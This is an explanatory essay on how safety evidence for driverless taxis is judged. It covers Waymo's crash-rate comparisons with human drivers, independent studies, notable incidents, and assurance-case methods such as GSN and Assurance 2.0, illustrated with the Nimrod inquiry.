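Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. At first, the order covered any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), mentions a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers rarely report such minor incidents to the police, so raw crash totals for automated vehicles and human drivers are not comparable. Since June 2025, NHTSA's thresholds have been closer to those for police reports.

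Waymo avoids much of this problem by comparing only three categories of crash: those that injured somebody, those that seriously injured or killed somebody, and those that set off an airbag. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to people both inside and outside the Waymo car. For the serious category, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown", so the latest count could be slightly low.

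Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also omit vehicles that were not hit. This makes the two sets of data consistent, but it excludes anyone who crashes while swerving around a stopped Waymo.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

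### Building the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo restricts both to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Waymo's cars do more of their driving in dense districts than human drivers do, and human drivers crash more often there. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. A taxi that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 5.

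The second adjustment is for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 per cent of all injury crashes, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes. People probably fail to report some of those too, so these two benchmarks may make human drivers look safer than they are.

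The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues provides a check on Waymo's injury benchmark. Without the under-reporting adjustment, the benchmark is 1.33 crashed vehicles per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the study's 1.33 and 1.73. In San Francisco, however, it is 4.56, against the study's 1.27. The study used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights the rate towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's method comes closer to comparing its cars with human drivers on the same trips, but its percentages for San Francisco depend heavily on that weighting.

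### The latest figures

Waymo's figures to June 2026 are as follows, with crashes given per million miles.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other studies suggest that the Waymo car is usually the one in front.

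In September 2026, Waymo announced that the data were "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The number is the crashes predicted by the benchmark minus those that happened, counting one injured person per crash. It includes the under-reporting adjustment, without which it would be about 510. That is still a large benefit, but it is an estimate that depends on assumptions about human drivers.

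Waymo's confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in the adjustments for location and under-reporting. For crash rates, Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval, which contains every long-run average that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For the percentage differences, it uses a related method that also accounts for chance in the human figures, though the human counts are so large that this hardly changes the result.

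### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. The 95 per cent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even at the upper end the fleet would have 85 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers.

Luck could explain a count of 3 serious crashes only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. If the San Francisco benchmark for serious injuries were too high by the whole gap between Waymo's injury figure and the IIHS one, the prediction for all cities would fall from 58 to about 34. Waymo's cars would still have had 91 per cent fewer serious crashes than predicted. In its previous update, to the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes, or 94 per cent, which also implies a count of 3. Its cars therefore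 seem to have had no serious crashes in the next 50 million miles.

For deaths, however, the conclusion depends on one or two fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet no better than human drivers would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's total mileage. The chance of it having none would be about 1 in 400, the chance of two or fewer 6 per cent, and the chance of three or fewer 15 per cent.

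At least two of the three serious crashes appear to have been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another car then struck him. Waymo's driving may have had little to do with either death, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, so the comparison has to include both crashes.

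Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish death figures separately. It cites other evidence, including a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, although the simulation tests only hazards that human drivers are known to meet. Claim (b), that the taxis cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, is therefore probably true of Waymo's fleet, but the road record has not yet established it.

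### Studies by others

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which American insurers fund, used a different method. They began with 977 incidents involving several companies between July 2021 and December 2024, and removed those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened under manual control. They read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or prominent company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer. They judged only 22 per cent of the incidents reportable or possibly reportable.

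Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven 50 million miles by then. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (interval 60 to 75 per cent). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

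The researchers depended on descriptions written by the companies, and these descriptions can be incomplete. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify them and compared its answers with the separate data fields in the same reports. The fields for the area of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of these from the descriptions alone. Descriptions also often left out facts that make a crash reportable, such as an airbag going off. Human readers may do better than the model, but they would also lack the missing facts.

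Under the same restrictions that IIHS used, Jang's model classified 26.8 per cent of the incidents as reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6 per cent. If the difference applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the IIHS result would fall from 68 to about 61 per cent.

Jang also compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so that companies that do not publish their mileage could be included. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about one eighth as often as they were hit from behind. This fits Waymo's own figures, but the mix of crashes can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

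Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on whether anybody called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the fleet's liability claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily-injury claims 92 per cent lower. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo took part, but Swiss Re has a financial reason to judge risk accurately.

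### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. Waymo replies that NHTSA publishes the crash reports, that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and that the method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. These are good replies about the crash data, but the mileage comes only from Waymo, and IIHS had to use it too. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes, and a company that sells rides by distance would find that hard to hide.

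A more serious gap is that the figures exclude freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and IIHS left freeways out because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. The figures are therefore no evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where speeds are higher and a stopped car is in more danger. California has since barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

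Critics also object that the benchmark includes human drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful driver may reasonably want to know whether the taxi is safer than she is. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on roads as they are. It would also like a benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

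Waymo's comparison with human drivers probably understates its advantage, because it doesn't account for the time of day. Its human mileage figures are annual averages, so it can't adjust for the hour. Human drivers crash more often at night, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average human driver. If so, adjusting for the hour would raise the human benchmark. The results are less reassuring about weather, because the five cities get little snow.

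Empty cars complicate the comparison with human drivers, because fewer people can be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside. Jang found that, among crashes serious enough to compare, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44 per cent. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity.

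Waymo says it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't be the main explanation. On a rough calculation, if Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, the injury rate might have been about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 72 per cent below the benchmark. Removing the under-reporting adjustment as well would leave a reduction of about 59 per cent.

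The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain, which is true for rare crashes but less so for injury crashes. Its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. In four weeks, they would have about 60 injury crashes at the benchmark rate and about 11 at Waymo's usual rate. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the company would probably notice within a month or so.

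The last objection is that a driverless car can cause harm without a collision, for example by leaving a passenger in a dangerous place or blocking an ambulance. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish road safety, which is about how a car moves through traffic, from "community safety", which is about the people whom a ride affects. Waymo says its figures include any crash that results when one of its cars stops unexpectedly, but this leaves out harm to a patient who waits longer for help because a stopped car is in the way.

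### What Tesla, Zoox and Cruise add

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) noted that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. The study included 53 incidents involving Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, 10 of which the researchers judged possibly reportable. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether 10 is a good result.

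Tesla publishes figures for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, which requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, against 0.23 million for the human benchmark. These figures measure the software and the driver together, and an alert driver may have prevented many collisions that the software would have caused. They also compare Tesla drivers with average drivers, whose cars are generally older. The figures therefore don't show how safe a Tesla would be with nobody at the wheel.

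Waymo's record does not show that its competitors are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of early driverless fleets in San Francisco with that of human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's rate over about a million miles was slightly lower than the human benchmark, but the rate for Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, was significantly higher than the benchmark. Both fleets operated in the same city under the same regulators, so location and regulation cannot explain the difference.

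### What mileage totals had not revealed

Five incidents exposed faults that mileage totals had not revealed. The first was on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, where an Uber car being tested killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. The car's human operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for a second to prevent false alarms.

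Driving more miles would have been a dangerous way to find this fault, because someone had to walk in front of the car to reveal it. A track test with a dummy and a bicycle could have revealed it without risk. Analysis could have found it even earlier, because any reasonable list of hazards for a city car would include pedestrians who cross away from crossings, and Uber's designers had not provided for them. The NTSB also criticised the company's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had relied on an operator to catch the software's mistakes but had not done enough to make sure the operator was watching.

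On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull out of the traffic. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over is usually sensible. A standard safe response was dangerous here, as it is when a vehicle stops on a level crossing.

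In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so it would have had to drive 2 to 20 times that far, on average, to encounter the problem once. Simulation was the better tool, provided that engineers let the simulated car continue after the impact. Koren and colleagues' search for collisions at a pedestrian crossing ended when the car hit somebody, which is when this fault began. Engineers could also have asked what the car would do if it was wrong about what it had hit.

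Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Crash statistics depend on such reports, so regulators need a way to check them, such as the car's own video.

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 followed cases in which its cars illegally passed stopped buses. They injured nobody, so the fault had no effect on the crash rate. According to a letter from NHTSA, the Austin school district had counted at least 19 such cases since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software.

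More miles helped reveal this problem, but only because somebody was looking for violations instead of collisions. If only one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child, a fleet may commit hundreds before a collision appears in the accident record. The requirement is also in traffic law, so Waymo could have tested it directly. The software recognised buses and often stopped before driving on, so a thorough test would vary how long the bus waits, where the children are and what the surrounding cars do. Repeating the same tests after the update might have shown that the repair was incomplete.

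On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. It explained afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request to staff at a control centre to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff could not keep up.

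Simple arithmetic could have revealed this, but millions more miles of ordinary driving would not have, because the fault lay in how the whole fleet shared its staff. Suppose that each of the imaginary company's 1,000 taxis asks for help once an hour, and each request takes half a minute. About 8 people can handle the requests if they arrive evenly. If a power cut makes every taxi ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100 people. It could check this in a drill by making a large part of the fleet ask for help at the same time. The drill would also be useful for security, since an attacker who could trigger requests for help across the fleet might block a city without controlling any of the taxis.

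The last of the five cases is the only one in which the car may have done nearly everything right. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a 9-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation, as Teoh and colleagues note. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Using a model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

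In the crash statistics, this is one more minor injury in a total of about 183 injury crashes. The comparison with a human driver also takes the car's initial speed of 17 mph for granted. If the car responded in half a second and then braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would have travelled about 7 metres before it hit the child at 6 mph. From 15 mph, it would have stopped in a little over 6 metres. These assumptions are rough, and the child would have been in a slightly different place, but the calculation suggests that driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision.

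Waymo could have examined this in advance by simulating children running out from behind parked cars outside a school at drop-off time, then repeating the runs at lower speeds. Driving more road miles eventually produced such a collision, but it did not show how much slower the car should have been going. The right speed depends on how much delay people will accept to protect a child nobody has seen yet.

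## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into one argument

The taxi company has a proof about its message-handling code, a report from testers who failed to reach the brakes, and five years of service records. Claim (a), that no outsider can command the brakes remotely, does not follow from any one of them. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from such evidence to a claim, so that someone outside the company can check each step.

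### Where safety cases came from

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It spread in Britain after an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted each offshore operator to write a safety case for its own installation as well as follow fixed rules. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the new system at the British regulator, defends it in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production ships carry different risks, and he argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology. Under the new system, the operator had to explain how it controlled the risks, and the regulator challenged the explanation.

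Tim Kelly, a researcher at the University of York, gives another reason in *Safety Cases* (2011). Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and a regulator can hardly judge whether the evidence is complete if it is scattered and nobody has written down the argument. In the 1990s, York and the London consultancy Adelard developed methods for writing it down. Both drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal reasoning and wanted engineers to write the case while they designed the system and maintain it for as long as the system was in use.

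### How engineers build a case

Engineers start with a top claim, such as "the taxis are safe in this city". They divide it into sub-claims that are easier to support, and continue until every remaining claim rests on evidence or a stated assumption. They also have to justify each division. For example, dividing "the taxis are safe" into one claim for each hazard works only if the list of hazards is complete. This condition is a *side-claim*, and it also needs support.

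Most engineers draw the argument as a diagram. York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) puts claims (called goals) in rectangles, the strategy for dividing them in parallelograms, and evidence in circles. Adelard's Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three kinds of element in its name. GSN also has a symbol for context, such as the operating domain, which needs no support because it is not a claim. Reviewers are least likely to question context, so recording the threat model there may leave one of the most doubtful parts of a security case unexamined.

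Engineers can also reuse the structure of an earlier argument as a pattern. York publishes two sets of guidance that include patterns for autonomous systems. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a learned component, from its safety requirements through its training data and testing to its installation in the vehicle. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, including what it does when it leaves its operating domain. The taxi company could use AMLAS for its pedestrian detector and SACE for the car. Engineers can use a pattern to notice a missing argument, but they still have to judge whether their own evidence is good enough. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of organisations reusing one another's patterns.

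### A case for claim (a), and four attacks on it

The company's first attempt has three sub-claims:

1. The brake controller acts on a network message only if it carries a valid company signature. The evidence is the proof.
2. No outsider can send a message with a valid signature. The evidence is five years of logs that contain no unauthorised brake command.
3. No outsider can reach the brakes by a route that avoids the message-handling code. The evidence is the six-week attack test of release 12.

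Claim (a) follows if all three sub-claims are true. Every remote command would then have to pass through the message-handling code and carry a signature, which an outsider can't supply.

A reviewer now looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. She begins with sub-claim 2. A thief with a control-room password could make the company's own computer sign a message, and the logs would show an ordinary command. The company has to change the system, so it decides that a stop command will also need a physical key kept in the control room. It also replaces the logs as evidence with a review of the signing computer and the published analysis of the signature method.

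Her second defeater is that the testers' failure in the attack test shows only what one team could do in six weeks. The company redesigns the taxi so that a single cable connects the networked computers to the brake controller, then has engineers inspect the wiring and every other input. The inspection becomes the main support for sub-claim 3, with the attack test as a check on it.

The reviewer also points out that the proof applies only to a particular program, which an intruder with access to the update system could replace. The company therefore makes the brake controller accept new software only through a cable at the depot. This makes the proven program harder to replace, but repairing a fault in it will now take weeks instead of hours.

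Finally, she notes that a radio jammer can stop a taxi without sending it a command. The company restricts claim (a) to messages and adds a separate claim about where the taxis stop when they lose contact.

The revised claim is that, with release 14, no outsider described in the January 2027 threat model can make a taxi brake by sending it a message. The old logs no longer support any part of this claim. The records of drills and repairs support only the separate claim about how quickly the company can block an attack, which matters if claim (a) turns out to be false.

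### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Its goal, according to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), is "indefeasible" confidence. The developers must have answered every credible objection so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. They may still have doubts, provided that they have identified them and expect them to make no difference. The method involves checking that the case is logically sound, estimating probabilities, searching for defeaters and assessing the doubts that remain.

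An assurance case must first be logically sound. Bloomfield and Rushby require the sub-claims in each step of the argument to guarantee the claim above them, whereas many engineers accept sub-claims that strongly suggest it. Without that guarantee, either the reasoning is wrong or a sub-claim is missing, and the gap may hide a dangerous flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another (such as a design and the program built from it), dividing a claim into parts, calculating a value, and attaching evidence. Because there are so few kinds, software can check that the steps fit together, though people still have to judge whether the premises are true.

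The method also separates what was measured from what the company wants to conclude. If four testers found no route to the brakes in six weeks, the company still has to justify the more useful claim that no route exists. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American aircraft that returned from combat in the Second World War, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines, not the fuselage, needed more armour, because planes hit in the engine had often been shot down and so were missing from the count.

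To weigh a piece of evidence *E* for a claim *C*, an assessor can ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is

log ( *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) )

Suppose the testers were certain to find no route to the brakes if none existed, but would also miss an existing route two times in three. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.18, where zero would mean that the evidence was worthless. If the testers find no route, an assessor who was undecided before the test should be only 60 per cent confident that none exists. A second, similar team would add less than the first, because we would already expect it to fail. A different method, such as automated analysis of the code, would probably add more.

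During the search for defeaters, anyone may attach a doubt to any part of the diagram. The engineers investigate it and, if it is justified, change the argument or the system. If it isn't, they record why, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to ask the same question. Until a defeater is resolved, the software marks the claims that depend on the disputed part as unsupported, but not as false. If somebody finds a mistake in the proof about signed messages, for example, the brake controller may still reject unsigned ones.

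Engineers can also build the whole case by starting from the claim "the taxi is unsafe" and trying to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of this approach on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage.

Some doubts remain because removing them is impossible or not worth the effort. The method treats a doubt as *significant* if its risk is above an agreed threshold, and engineers must then remove the doubt or reduce the risk. A *minor* doubt has a risk below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. If a code-analysis tool leaves some warnings that people have to check by eye, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 might be acceptable but not 100. Minor doubts are *manageable* if their combined risk stays below the threshold, and *negligible* doubts are harmless in any number.

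The weak point of this method is its stopping rule, because developers can be confident that no serious objection remains when they have merely failed to think of one. An outside reviewer who benefits from finding objections is a better safeguard than a stricter definition of confidence.

### Putting a number on confidence

Companies often want to know whether more evidence is worth its cost, but they can't tell how confident to be just from knowing that an argument is sound. Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, note that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates that were far too low, despite their engineers' concerns.

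Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims. With 50 pieces of evidence, each 95 per cent convincing, this gives 8 per cent confidence in the top claim, however good the argument. The method they published in December 2025 accounts for how the sub-claims support the claim above. The table shows their results for three sub-claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

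| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with nothing known about how they are related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | average, weighted 50:30:20 | 86.5% |
| All address the same concerns | the highest of the three | 90% |
| Each gives independent grounds for the same claim | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

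In the second row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the levels of confidence in the later sub-claims, assuming the earlier ones are true. The same three judgements can give a confidence of anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, so an assessor should question the choice of row before the individual figures.

The taxi company needs all three sub-claims to support claim (a). Suppose its assessors are 98 per cent confident in the first, 95 per cent in the second if the first is true, and 90 per cent in the third if both are true. Their confidence in claim (a) is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 84 per cent. The third sub-claim contributes the most doubt, so further work on other routes to the brakes would probably help most.

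Confidence combines differently when independent pieces of evidence support the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts, 5 and 10 per cent, leaves 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by 90 per cent, their confidence that the two methods are independent, and get 89.5 per cent. This is less than testing gave by itself, which can't be right if the automated analysis also supports the claim. If the methods aren't independent, testing still gives 95 per cent confidence. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

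Multiplying doubts can also give too much credit to weak evidence. Suppose an inspection gives 90 per cent confidence that there is no other route to the brakes, and the attack test alone gives 60 per cent. Multiplying the doubts cuts the remaining doubt from 10 to 4 per cent. If the assessors started out undecided, at 50 per cent, Bayes' rule cuts it only to about 7 per cent, because the test alone would raise their confidence by just 10 points. The two calculations nearly agree when each piece of evidence is strong. The example supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to check the weight of the evidence before doing any of this arithmetic.

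Earlier methods had worse problems. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of them. By changing the inventors' own examples slightly, they made every method produce an implausible result. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to three kinds of counterexample:

- **One weak claim among many.** If 19 sub-claims are strong and one is very weak, an average stays high, although the weak one may be the hazard that kills somebody. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their assessors would have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating anything.
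- **Splitting a claim.** Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5. If an engineer splits the strong one into ten parts, each still at 95, the average rises to 90.9 although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part would have less evidence behind it. A simpler answer is to give the ten parts together the same weight as the original claim, which keeps the average at 72.5.
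- **An incomplete hazard list.** In one method, cutting the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4. In the new method, which multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, the result falls from 89.9 per cent to almost zero.

The first reply depends on people noticing the weak claim, so the arithmetic is safe only after a good review. Graydon and Holloway also complained that inventors usually support their methods with an example that gives a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Worked examples are the only evidence for the new method so far. In a survey that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, practitioners doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement to a number.

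Even a rough estimate of its confidence in the case can help the company work out how much its risk depends on the argument being right. Suppose it expects one successful attack in 1,000 years if the case is right, and one in 10 years if it is wrong. With 84 per cent confidence in the case, the expected rate is 0.84 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.1 successful attacks a year, or about one in 60 years. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so better protection against the attacks already in the case would hardly reduce it.

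### Why a security case expires

A safety case can become stronger while the system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an aircraft regulator needs confidence in only the first few aircraft for the first few months, and that those flights then provide evidence for the next period. But a security case includes the threat model as a premise, and that premise can become false as attackers improve, even if the taxis don't change.

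The company should therefore date its threat model and list the events that will reopen the case, such as a published attack on a similar car or the theft of design documents. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 would be such an event, because sub-claim 2 assumes that nobody can forge a signature. An engineer would attach a defeater to that assumption, and the software would show that sub-claim 2 and claim (a) had lost their support. She would then need to check which signature method the taxis use and whether the weaknesses affect it.

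Reopening the case is useful only if the developer also acts in time. Bloomfield and Rushby analyse an example that Barrett and colleagues devised for a dangerous function of an AI system. The claim is that the developer will take the function out of service within a week if new kinds of cyber attack make it unsafe. The developer must detect the attack within a day (48 per cent confidence), revise the safety case within five days (81 per cent) and take the system offline within one more day (56 per cent). Each stage depends on the one before, so confidence in the whole sequence is only 22 per cent. Raising confidence in detection to 90 per cent would raise the overall figure to 41 per cent.

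The taxi company also needs to decide in advance what the taxis will do while the case is open. If the doubt concerns signatures, the company could keep the fleet running but make the brake controllers ignore all stop commands from the network. It would then be unable to stop a faulty taxi remotely, so it would need to check the safety case too.

Attackers also affect how the company should combine its figures. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that each of two routes into the taxi is closed and 50 per cent confident about a third. An attacker can choose the third route every time. All three must be closed for the claim to hold, so confidence in it can't be more than 50 per cent. The average of 83 per cent would be reasonable if these were ordinary hazards of equal importance.

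Although a safety case benefits from many readers, publishing a detailed security case shows attackers which assumptions to test. The company could give the full version only to the regulator and an outside reviewer, and publish the claims, the kinds of attacker covered and the date of the last review.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel met a hot pipe on Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

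Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how the Nimrod safety case failed. The ministry had given the whole job to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The writers had left 40 per cent of the risks open or without proper protection, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They also didn't deal with the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

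Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, although its service record included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. They had accepted the top claim before examining the evidence, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases some years earlier, during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. People told him that companies had hired consultants to write the documents and that auditors had followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

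Diagrams did not prevent these problems. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also thought that a chart which starts from the goal of showing an aircraft is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wanted engineers to write "risk cases" instead, so that they would focus on managing risk rather than assuming safety. These would be short and easy to understand, and operators and maintenance staff would help write them. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

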